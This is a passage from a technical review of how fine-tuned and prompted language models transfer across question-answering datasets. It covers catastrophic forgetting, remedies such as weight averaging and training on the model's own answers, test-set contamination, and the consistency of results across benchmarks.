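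The table gives exact-match scores on two sets of trivia questions, again with one worked example and no passage. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 17.6 on TriviaQA and 9.7 on Web Questions. SNLI is similar to RTE but has three labels, and OpenbookQA has multiple-choice science questions answered with a letter.

| Fine-tuned on | TriviaQA, ordinary | TriviaQA, two stages | Web Questions, ordinary | Web Questions, two stages |
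|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.2 | 17.6 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| SNLI | 4.5 | 20.6 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.1 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored close to zero on most of these tests. The two-stage method kept or slightly raised the model's original scores. It also scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the training task in all three cases (81.6 against 77.2 on OpenbookQA).

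Training on tasks with different formats also helps preserve the model's performance on other tasks. When the team mixed RTE with English–French translation and used ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 15.8 on TriviaQA, against 0.2 after RTE alone. This may be one reason why instruction tuning, which mixes dozens of formats, improves performance on unseen tasks. Adding a worked example to each RTE input did not help, and the model scored 0.03 on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues got better results with worked examples, but on generation tasks, whose outputs vary much more than RTE's two labels.

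The severity of the collapse varies by model. PaLM 8B, a decoder-only Google model, dropped only from 44.7 to 37.1 on TriviaQA after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on translation. Yang and colleagues found that copies of Llama 2 trained on a classification task mostly wrote labels when asked for summaries or questions. All the prompts had started with the same marker. When given differently worded prompts, a copy trained on product reviews could summarise again but still failed to write questions.

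Fine-tuning can lower a model's performance on a new dataset even when that dataset has the same format as the training data. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions, lowered performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers suspected that training on the option letters had interfered with the model's use of letters on unrelated questions.

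Two reading-comprehension datasets usually have fairly similar formats, so format specialization should hurt transfer between them less than transfer between RTE and trivia. It can still affect the length and form of an answer. The Mistral copy trained on Natural Questions, when asked what to do after a change in income, replied "Recalculate my monthly payment", a phrase copied from the document with the wrong pronoun. But format specialization cannot explain why the other copy gave Larkin Smith's town of birth when asked for the county.

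### Distorting the pretrained features

Another explanation applies to models that get a new output layer for fine-tuning. BERT, for example, gets two randomly initialized vectors that it uses to mark the start and end of an answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically how a poorly initialized output layer can damage the layers below it.

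They studied a simple model that computes v·Bx, where x is the input, B is the pretrained part and v is the new output layer. As an invented example, suppose each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. Pretraining has found the right feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The correct output layer is v = 1, but v starts at 0. In all the training examples, x₂ is 0.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ until v × b₁ = 1, which happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Because x₂ is always 0 in the training data, b₂ stays at 1. The model is now perfect on data like its training examples, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10 it gives 7.9 instead of 10. The pretrained feature was correct for both kinds of input, and training changed it for only one of them.

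The remedy is to train the output layer first while the pretrained part stays frozen. In the example, v then goes to 1 and every output is correct, so fine-tuning afterward changes nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on image recognition, with ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
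| Fine-tuning all weights | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Training the output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Training the output layer first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

They also tested the proposed cause. In one experiment, fine-tuning changed the model's internal representation of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones, by 0.0188 against 0.0167 on average, as the theory predicts. Training the output layer first made both changes about twenty times smaller. Stopping the fine-tuning early was not enough, even when they used the unfamiliar images to choose the stopping point.

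Fine-tuning all the weights was still better when the pretrained features were poor or the new data closely resembled the old. On CIFAR-10.1, a set collected in much the same way as the training images, it reached 92.3% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for training only the output layer. The closest equivalent in question answering is the new Wikipedia set, where fine-tuned models' scores fell very little.

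The team did not test language models, and the evidence from question answering is mixed. Models that write their answers reuse the pretrained output layer. In the 2022 comparison, they were more robust than models with a new span predictor after training on small samples, as the theory predicts, but probably only a little more robust after training on all of SQuAD. This kind of distortion also cannot explain the losses of Llama 2 and Mistral, which kept their original output layers.

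### Keeping the weights close to the original

If large changes to the weights do the damage, a developer can limit them or partly undo them. Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, compared several such methods on Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning on SQuAD. One was LoRA. Another was weight averaging, which mixes each weight of the original and the fine-tuned model:

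W = (1 − α) · W_original + α · W_fine-tuned

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the fine-tuned model.

Their own method restores 90% of the weights to their original values after training. To choose which weights keep their fine-tuned values, they give each one the score |d| · (1 − m / |w|), where w is the original weight, d is its change during fine-tuning, and m is the average size of the weights in the same matrix. The score is highest for large changes to weights that were already large. The idea is that a change of the same size disrupts the model more when the original weight is small.

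The table gives F1 on SQuAD and the average score on four general tests, which cover knowledge in English, knowledge in Chinese, school mathematics and programming.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | F1 on SQuAD | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.1 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | 64.6 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuned, then averaged with the original | 63.9 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuned, then 90% of weights restored | 63.7 | 60.6 |
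| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA, then 3% of the changes removed | 64.4 | 62.0 |

Fine-tuning all the weights raised the model's SQuAD score by 27 points but cut its programming score from 59.1 to 0 and its mathematics score from 79.2 to 2.1. Scores this low suggest that the model answered everything with short phrases, as format specialization predicts. The other methods kept almost all of the gain on SQuAD and lost much less on other tasks. Qwen2 7B followed the same pattern.

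The SQuAD scores are oddly low for a fine-tuned model. BERT reached 91.0 in 2018, so something in the set-up or scoring must be unusual, and comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other studies.

These tests also do not measure transfer between question-answering datasets, and a method that preserves performance on them may not preserve that transfer. In the 2022 comparison, LoRA and similar methods were no more robust across reading-comprehension datasets than fine-tuning every weight. The Mistral copies that lost up to 16 points on MuSiQue were also trained with LoRA. But weight averaging looks useful for keeping a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026), merging a Llama model trained on clinical text with the general Llama 3.1 8B Instruct restored its ability to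 follow instructions, and the merged models still did well on medical tasks.

### Training on the model's own correct answers

The remedy with the best evidence on reading comprehension is to change the training answers. When asked whether a driver needs insurance to register a car, Mistral gave a correct answer with a log-probability of −2.4. It assigned a log-probability of −109.9 to the dataset's answer, which means the same thing. Training on the dataset's wording pushes the model to change how it writes even where it already answers correctly.

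Gupta and colleagues therefore ran the original model on every training question and had a stronger language model judge the answers. They trained on the original model's answer when it was acceptable and on the dataset's answer otherwise. This mostly taught the model to abstain, because it already handled answerable questions well.

The copies trained this way beat the original prompted model on all three datasets, including those they had not been trained on. On MuSiQue they scored 62.3 and 65.3, compared with 61.7 for the original and 45.5 and 48.8 for the copies trained on the datasets' answers. The human judges also rated the copy trained on MultiDoc2Dial higher than the original on MuSiQue, at 2.78 against 2.47. On four general tests, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% or 16.7%, depending on the dataset, while the new method lowered them by about 2%.

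The gain on MuSiQue after training on Natural Questions is only 0.6 points, too small to matter, so the method mainly avoids the loss there. It also needs an extra run of the model over the whole training set and a reliable judge.

*Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the method, which adds a step for questions the model gets wrong. The model rewrites the dataset's answer in its own words, and the team trains on that version if it is still correct. On Natural Questions, 66% of the training answers were the model's own, 26% were its paraphrases of the dataset's answers, and 8% came directly from the dataset.

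| Version of Mistral-7B-Instruct | Accuracy on Natural Questions | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, prompted | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the dataset's answers | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the dataset's answers, all paraphrased | 67.1 | 61.8 |
| Fine-tuned on own answers and paraphrases | 67.1 | 62.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model worse even on the dataset it trained on. This result depends partly on the judge, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is the same model the team was fine-tuning and may give higher marks to answers worded like its own. The team checked 200 of its decisions by hand and found 86% correct, so differences of a few points are uncertain. On Natural Questions, paraphrasing every answer worked as well as the careful selection, which suggests that the wording of the training answers matters more.

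### Training a prompt rewriter

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train a smaller model to rewrite instructions for it. *TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The small model expands a bare instruction such as "Answer the question" into a fuller prompt, Llama answers with it, and other language models grade both the answer and the prompt. Reinforcement learning then trains the small model to earn a higher average of the two grades.

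On 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, Llama answered 56.3% correctly with the plain instruction, 48.8% with prompts from the rewriter before training, and 59.2% with prompts from the rewriter after training. Training clearly improved the rewriter. The trained rewriter's advantage over the plain instruction is less certain, because the team trained each model only once and chance alone could produce a 3-point difference on a test of this size.

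The gain from rewriting the prompt is much smaller than the roughly 20 points that fine-tuning added to Mistral's score on its own training datasets, but the language model keeps all its original abilities. The two gains are not directly comparable, because the Mistral test included unanswerable questions and scored answers differently. If a rewritten prompt does badly on another dataset, the developer can read it, change it or go back to the plain instruction.

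## Whether the test passages are new to a prompted model

Comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted models usually count a dataset as unfamiliar if it differs from the one used for fine-tuning. That works for a model fine-tuned on SQuAD, since its developer knows which questions it trained on. But a general-purpose language model has trained on a large part of the public web, where many of these datasets have been available since 2019 or earlier. If its training data include the test questions or the passages they are based on, a problem called contamination, its score on a "new" dataset may partly reflect memory.

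### How test material gets into training data

The web pages a model learns from can include test questions and their answers, because researchers build new datasets from old ones, and papers and blog posts print test questions as examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, traced leaked questions from several tests to such pages. A model that has memorised a question can answer it without using the passage.

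A model can also train on a passage without the question, since the Wikipedia and CNN articles behind datasets such as SQuAD and NewsQA are public. It may then be able to answer without using the passage it is given, because facts such as Beyoncé's childhood religion appear on many pages besides the SQuAD passage. The model will have the same advantage on other well-known subjects but not on a hospital's private records, so its test scores may be a poor guide for the hospital.

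Developers also add question-answering datasets on purpose, as part of instruction tuning. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, prompted the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with questions from a range of datasets, including DROP and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Flan-T5's instruction tuning had included training questions from all but one of these datasets. The model had therefore trained on those datasets' question types and answer styles, though not necessarily on the test questions. By contrast, the instruction data for Mistral 7B left out the standard collections of language tasks, according to its release information.

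### Searching the training data

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training data for the test material. Brown and colleagues flagged a test example if any run of 8 to 13 words in it, depending on the dataset, also occurred in GPT-3's training data. They flagged over 90% of the examples from SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and DROP. In *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a Google language model, a similar search flagged 7,353 of the 7,354 QuAC validation examples.

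These rates are high because the search covers the passage as well as the question, and a passage copied from Wikipedia will almost always match. When Brown and colleagues read a sample of the matches from the three datasets, they found the source text in the training data but not the questions and answers.

Xu and colleagues used a stricter rule. They took the 50-character string starting at each word of a test item and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of these strings occurred in the training text. For SQuAD, they sampled 1,000 items and searched for the passages, not the questions.

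| Training text | Dirty SQuAD passages |
|---|---|
| The Pile, a collection from 2020 | 2.8% |
| DCLM-baseline, web text up to 2022 | 40.1% |
| Common Crawl, January 2025 | 2.7% |
| Common Crawl, February 2025 | 33.0% |

The two Common Crawl snapshots in the table were taken about a month apart, but their rates differ twelvefold. A few sites with copies of the dataset could account for that. In DCLM-baseline, 401 passages were dirty and only 9 more matched in part, which also suggests whole copies rather than scattered quotations. So one model may have trained on many SQuAD passages and another on few, even if both used public web text from the same year.

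The search can also miss text because of small differences in formatting, since it requires identical characters, including capitals. The Pile's rate of 2.8% looks too low, because the Pile contains a copy of English Wikipedia. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) adds that no search for shared word sequences will find a rephrased test question.

### Whether contamination raises scores

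An overlap matters only if it helps the model. Researchers usually check this by comparing a model's score on the whole test with its score on the examples they did not flag. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the difference the estimated performance gain:

gain = score on all examples − score on clean examples

They divide the gain by its standard error, which is σ / √N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full test and N is the number of clean examples. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and 68% of the 600 clean ones. The gain is 2 points and its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3) / √600, or about 1.9 points, so the gain is roughly as large as chance alone would produce.

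The team ran this check on 13 tests with seven models, four from Meta's first Llama family and three from the Pythia family, which were trained on the Pile. They varied the search method and the threshold for flagging an example. On TriviaQA, the two best methods detected a significant gain for all seven models. On Natural Questions, no method detected a significant gain for more than two models. High overlap did not always come with a gain. The searches flagged up to about half of the Social IQa examples but detected no gain for any model.

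The TriviaQA result matters for the 2022 comparison of 350 models by Awadalla and colleagues, which used TriviaQA as one of its 15 datasets. Two of its prompted model families, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, were also trained on the Pile, and the comparison did not correct for this. Part of the prompted models' apparent robustness on TriviaQA could therefore come from memorization, although the effect on an average of 15 datasets would be small unless other datasets had the same problem.

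For SQuAD, the overlap seems to have little effect on scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM-baseline, the training text in which Xu and colleagues found 40% of the sampled SQuAD passages. The paper reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored slightly better on the SQuAD questions that were not dirty than on the full set. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), likewise estimates that 52% of Natural Questions is contaminated, with virtually no effect on the scores. One reason may be that models rarely store ordinary text word for word. When Meta prompted Llama 3 70B with English text from its training data, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.6% of cases.

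In these checks, as Wei and colleagues point out about their own, the clean examples may differ from the rest in other ways. Questions about famous people are more likely to match something on the web, and they may also be easier or harder to answer from the passage. Memory could therefore help a model even when the measured gain is zero.

Outsiders can do none of this when the training data are private, but they can run tests that use only the model's outputs. Some tests measure the probability the model gives to the rarest words in an example. Others check whether it can complete an example from its opening, or whether it gives the dataset's published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that such tests do not detect contamination accurately. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) applied two of them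 to OPT, one of the model families in the 2022 comparison, and to OLMo 2, using datasets about whether one sentence implies another. Most results were inconclusive.

### Invented documents

Another approach is to write new passages that cannot be in any model's training data. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired a company whose 80 to 90 writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each. The documents cover 17 topics, such as local news and company policies, and describe invented people, places and events, including a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University".

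Other workers wrote five questions about each document after reading only a shortened version of it, so that some questions would have no answer in the full text. A third group answered the questions from the full document and marked about 20% as unanswerable. The team released the 89,770 questions in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025, so that for a while there would always be a part that no model could have trained on.

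The RepLiQA paper tested 18 language models on the first part of its dataset, and most of them also on TriviaQA. It then tested some of the models on the same questions without the document. The table gives recall. The RepLiQA scores without a document exclude the unanswerable questions.

| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
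| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |

GPT-4o did better on TriviaQA without the document than with it, so its TriviaQA score is almost no evidence of how well it reads. This is less of a problem with SQuAD, at least for small models such as the OLMo versions described earlier, which could seldom answer SQuAD questions without the passage.

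Every model tested on both TriviaQA and RepLiQA had lower recall on RepLiQA, by 9 to 40 points. Monteiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the models rely on memory. But TriviaQA's answers are usually names of two or three words, while many of RepLiQA's are full sentences. The prompt told the models to answer as briefly as possible, which lowers recall against a full-sentence reference answer even when the model's answer is correct.

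GPT-4o's F1 fell from 83.4 on TriviaQA to 61.9 on RepLiQA, about as much as its recall did. Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 rose from 33.2 to 55.4, because its answers contained many extra words, which lowered F1 more against TriviaQA's short references. The drop in recall therefore reflects both the loss of remembered facts and a change in answer style, and the experiment cannot separate them.

Comparing model sizes is more informative, since both models are scored against the same reference answers. Llama 3 70B led Llama 3 8B by 16 points of F1 on TriviaQA but by only 5 on RepLiQA. Without documents, the larger model led by 25 points in recall on TriviaQA. Much of a larger model's advantage on familiar subjects therefore seems to come from its greater knowledge, so tests on those subjects will exaggerate its advantage in reading comprehension over a small fine-tuned model.

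The team also tested one language model fine-tuned for question answering, a version of Llama 3 8B called ChatQA. In the paper's table, ChatQA's recall on RepLiQA was 57.2, compared with 54.8 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. On TriviaQA, ChatQA's recall was 63.5, compared with 71.0 for the ordinary model. The paper's text describes the opposite, a loss on RepLiQA and a small gain on TriviaQA, so either the table or the text contains an error. The team did not test an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa.

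Language models probably wrote some of the text in RepLiQA's documents, which were meant to be written by people. The company said its writers used no language models, but 25 documents end with a bracketed note that the conclusion is missing because the user or the instructions asked for this, and about 130 contain unfilled blanks such as "[Your Company]". The events would still be invented, but the style would be familiar to a model. All five parts of the dataset have been public since June 2025, so models trained since then may have learned from any of them.

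### Passages that contradict the model's memory

Researchers can also alter a real passage so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions whose answers are names, dates or numbers and replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, a model that answers from the passage should give "Taiwan", while one that answers from memory will give "Germany".

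They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the change, and calculated the memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model still gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. A ratio of 0 means the model never gave the original answer.

All the models in this experiment were fine-tuned. Versions of T5, which generates its answers, were trained on Natural Questions or NewsQA with one retrieved passage per question. The Natural Questions version gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the NewsQA version up to 75%. This share was highest for questions that appeared in the training data or whose answers did. On these questions, it rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

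RoBERTa, which marks a span in the passage, had a ratio close to zero, which was almost inevitable because the passage no longer contained the original answer. But it chose some other wrong span at least 15% of the time, and 27% on NewsQA, which it had not trained on. Some of these errors come from the altered text. When the researchers answered a sample of the altered questions themselves, they agreed with the substitute answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original passages and answers.

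The ratio depends on how a model was trained. Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to T5's training set and cut its ratio on the Natural Questions training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. T5's exact match score on unaltered NewsQA questions, which it had not trained on, rose from 21.4 to 25.8. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained to read many passages at once.

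Newer prompted models follow a passage more readily, sometimes even when it is false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which models followed a fluent false passage 96% of the time, and suggests that the T5 models resisted partly because swapping a name makes a text less convincing. It also cites a test by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted the correct answer the model had learned in training. In reading comprehension, the correct answer is the one in the passage, so following the passage would raise a model's score.

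Unfamiliar names still lower accuracy. *MemoReason* (2026) tests seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, on reasoning questions about documents in which made-up names replace real ones. Replacing every name lowered accuracy significantly. With partial replacement, accuracy was lowest when about half the names were made up and partly recovered as that share grew. Real names in false statements seem to lower accuracy more than invented names do, because the model has memorized facts about the real ones that contradict the document.

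### Which kind of system each effect favours

Contamination and instruction tuning on the test dataset both give the prompted model an advantage when scores on new data are compared. Developers could give a fine-tuned model the same advantage by training it on that dataset, but in a transfer experiment they deliberately leave it out.

If a comparison measures drops from SQuAD, the direction of the bias depends on which dataset is contaminated. A prompted model that has memorised SQuAD questions scores higher on SQuAD, which makes its drop to other datasets look larger and its effective robustness lower. Contamination of the other datasets has the opposite effect. This makes it even harder to use SQuAD as the reference for both fine-tuned and prompted models.

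Test passages can also appear in the pretraining data of fine-tuned models. BERT's included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. But a span predictor can only answer with words from the passage, so memorized text probably affects its answers less than those of a model that generates free text. Passages altered to change the answer therefore favour span predictors, which cannot return the old answer if it no longer appears in the passage.

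For fine-tuned models, the training questions may be a larger source of memorised answers. Before Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to its training data, their T5 scored 62.7 exact match on Natural Questions development questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 32.9 on the others. The second group may be harder, but if part of the gap comes from memorised answers, the model's in-distribution score is too high, and its drop on other datasets makes it look worse at transfer than it is.

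## Whether a result on one test set holds on others

A model that does well on one new test set may not do well on another. In the transfer tests among five datasets, the BERT model trained on Natural Questions tied with the SQuAD model on TriviaQA but scored 16 points lower on NewsQA. A researcher who tested only on TriviaQA would have concluded that the two models transfer equally well. Several studies have examined how common such differences between test sets are, though many used other language tasks.

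### 101 pairs of training and test data

Gupta and colleagues at the University of Utah (not the IBM team that fine-tuned Mistral) checked which of the usual transfer tests are still hard. They collected the pairs of training and test datasets used in 177 computational linguistics papers from 2020 to 2022, and had 101 pairs after dropping the less common training datasets. The tasks included reading comprehension, judging whether a review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Some of the test sets were challenge sets, designed to make models fail.

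The team fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and OPT families. They considered a pair of datasets no longer useful for research if at least one model scored over 90% on data like its training data and lost no more than 3 points on the other dataset. Fourteen pairs met this standard. For example, the largest T5 model, trained on sentences from film reviews, correctly classified 96% of such sentences and 97% of Yelp reviews.

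None of the 14 pairs involved reading comprehension. Among models trained on SQuAD, the best F1 was 66.6 on NewsQA and 66.5 on Natural Questions, which were 24.9 and 26.4 points below those models' SQuAD scores. BERT got only 41.1 and 48.7 in the five-dataset comparison, but that study included unanswerable questions, so better models explain only part of the improvement.

### Choosing models by the size of the drop

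For each pair, the team also reported the model with the best difference between its scores on the new dataset and the training dataset. The table shows some of these results for reading comprehension, in F1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Score on training dataset | Score on test dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | SQuAD | T5-Large | 21.8 | 87.9 | +66.1 |
| NewsQA | TriviaQA | OPT 6.7B | 60.3 | 79.7 | +19.4 |
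| NewsQA | QuAC | T5 11B | 23.1 | 11.0 | −12.1 |
| SQuAD | RelationExtraction | GPT-2 | 76.1 | 74.9 | −1.3 |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | OPT 13B | 91.3 | 83.6 | −7.8 |
| SQuAD | NewsQA | OPT 13B | 91.3 | 66.5 | −24.8 |
| SQuAD | QuAC | GPT-2 | 76.1 | 16.4 | −59.7 |

The 66-point gain in the first row, for T5-Large moving from NewsQA to SQuAD, partly reflects the model's very low score of 21.8 on NewsQA, its own training dataset. The OPT and GPT-2 models in the same table scored around 60 on NewsQA after training on it. Something probably went wrong when the T5 models answered NewsQA questions, perhaps with the long articles or the form of the answers. Choosing the model with the largest gain favors cases like this, because a low score on the training dataset increases the gain as much as a high score on the new one.

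T5's developers had also included SQuAD and other labelled datasets in its pretraining, so some of the 87.9 may come from that earlier training.

The two QuAC rows show the same problem. The GPT-2 model trained on SQuAD lost 60 points and the T5 model trained on NewsQA lost only 12, yet GPT-2 scored higher on QuAC. On RelationExtraction, GPT-2 had the smallest drop of the SQuAD-trained models, but its score of 74.9 is well below the 87.1 that T5 11B reached after training on Natural Questions. Some stronger SQuAD-trained models probably also scored higher than GPT-2 there, but dropped further from their SQuAD scores. Using effective robustness instead would not fix this, because a faulty score on the training dataset also lowers the score that the trend line predicts.

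The selection rule matters less when all the strong models score similarly on the training dataset. For SQuAD-trained models, choosing the model with the highest score gives 66.6 on NewsQA and 66.5 on Natural Questions, and choosing the one with the smallest drop gives 66.5 and 65.6.

### Mistral 7B against the best fine-tuned models

The Utah team also tested Mistral 7B with worked examples in its prompt. The table compares it with the best SQuAD-trained model on each test set. Quoref questions require working out what pronouns and other expressions refer to, and AddSent adds a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages.

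| Test set | Best fine-tuned model, F1 | Drop from SQuAD | Mistral 7B, eight examples, F1 | Drop from SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 66.5 | 26.4 | 66.9 | 17.2 |
| NewsQA | 66.6 | 24.9 | 56.2 | 27.9 |
| Quoref | 64.1 | 27.7 | 71.5 | 12.5 |
| AddSent | 84.1 | 9.7 | 74.1 | 9.9 |

The result depends on the test set. Mistral tied with the best fine-tuned model on Natural Questions, lost by 10 points on NewsQA and won by 7 on Quoref. The comparison favors the fine-tuned models, since the best of up to 19 was chosen by its score on the test set itself.

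Mistral may have had an advantage too. It scored 66.9 on Natural Questions both when the team treated that dataset as familiar and when they treated it as new to a model prompted for SQuAD, so the worked examples in its prompt apparently did not come from SQuAD. If they came from the test dataset, Mistral's prompt showed eight examples of that dataset's questions and answer style, which the fine-tuned models did not have.

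Choosing a prompt by the size of its drop is misleading here as well. The team's list of Mistral's smallest drops gives scores of 54.3 on SQuAD and 42.1 on NewsQA, a loss of 12 points. These scores probably come from a prompt without examples. With eight examples, Mistral loses 28 points, but both scores are much higher.

### Rankings of training methods

A developer might also want to know whether a training method that works well on one dataset works well on others. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested this with 20 methods published between 2016 and 2020, from BiDAF to BERT and its successors. They trained a separate model for each method and dataset and tested it on questions from the same dataset, so no trained model had to transfer to another dataset.

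They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The 20 methods form 190 pairs. For SQuAD and NewsQA, τ was 0.87, so about 178 pairs were in the same order on both datasets and 12 were in the opposite order. For SQuAD and Natural Questions, τ was 0.84. The lowest value among the six datasets with human-written questions was 0.69, between Natural Questions and DROP, so about 29 pairs were reversed.

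A method that beat another on SQuAD usually beat it on NewsQA as well, even though a model trained on SQuAD loses about 25 points when tested on NewsQA. Progress on SQuAD produced better methods for reading comprehension generally, but a developer would still need to train on the new data to get the full benefit. Liu and colleagues found that 20,000 SQuAD examples, instead of about 88,000, were enough to rank the methods in nearly the same order.

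The correlations are high partly because the methods differ so much in quality. Some are models with no pretraining, which score below pretrained models on almost every dataset. Methods of similar quality are more likely to switch ranks from one dataset to another.

The way researchers build a dataset can also change how methods rank on it. ReCoRD, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions on news, had a lower correlation with SQuAD because its creators had removed every question that a strong model without pretraining could answer. Methods weaker than that model did badly on the remaining questions, and their order there had little to do with their SQuAD scores. Stronger methods ranked similarly on both datasets.

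### Partial correlation

Boglioni and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar dataset also does so on another. Correlating the two scores would not answer this, because better models tend to score higher on both, as in the comparison of 350 models.

Partial correlation removes this shared influence. The researchers fine-tune a model and save copies of it, called checkpoints, at several points during training. They test each checkpoint on familiar data and on several unfamiliar test sets. Then, for each unfamiliar set, they fit a curve that predicts a checkpoint's score there from its score on the familiar data. The residual is the part that the curve does not explain:

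e = actual score − predicted score

The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals. A residual is similar to effective robustness, except that the curve comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many models.

Here is an invented example with four checkpoints and straight lines as the curves.

| Checkpoint | Familiar data | Set A, actual | Set A, predicted | Residual A | Set B, actual | Set B, predicted | Residual B |
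|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 39 | 40 | −1 |
| 2 | 70 | 53 | 55 | −2 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 3 | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 61 | 60 | +1 |
| 4 | 90 | 67 | 65 | +2 | 69 | 70 | −1 |

The scores on A and B rise together, with a correlation of 0.91. But the residuals have a correlation of −1, and every checkpoint that scores above its prediction on A scores below its prediction on B. A researcher who used A to choose the checkpoint that transfers best relative to its familiar score would therefore choose one that transfers poorly to B by the same measure.

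### No stable pattern in OLMo 2 and OPT

The team applied this to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, then tested them on the other dataset and six more. They removed the neutral sentence pairs, which left two possible answers, so guessing would get 50%.

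The partial correlations between test sets showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were not stronger in larger models, and the choice of training dataset made little difference. Fitting straight lines instead of flexible curves hardly changed the results.

The accuracy of the two largest models after training on SNLI also depends heavily on the test set. HANS, ANLI and PAWS contain examples designed to defeat models that rely on superficial cues.

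| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (training dataset) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

The models are nearly equal on the training dataset, on MNLI and on RTE. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, and OLMo 2 leads by 20 on PAWS.

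The experiment has several weaknesses. OPT was close to guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so its residuals there would be mostly chance and their correlations unstable in any case. The team ran each training only three times. The method also compares checkpoints of one model during one kind of training, whereas a developer usually chooses between different models.

The inference results may not apply directly to question answering. Several of the test sets target particular shortcuts, and a model can avoid one shortcut while relying on another. Most reading-comprehension datasets were not designed to target shortcuts, and they may have more in common with one another. Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models were above the fine-tuned models' trend on most of their 15 datasets, with exceptions such as SearchQA. This pattern is more consistent than any in the inference results, but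 it is a difference between methods rather than checkpoints.
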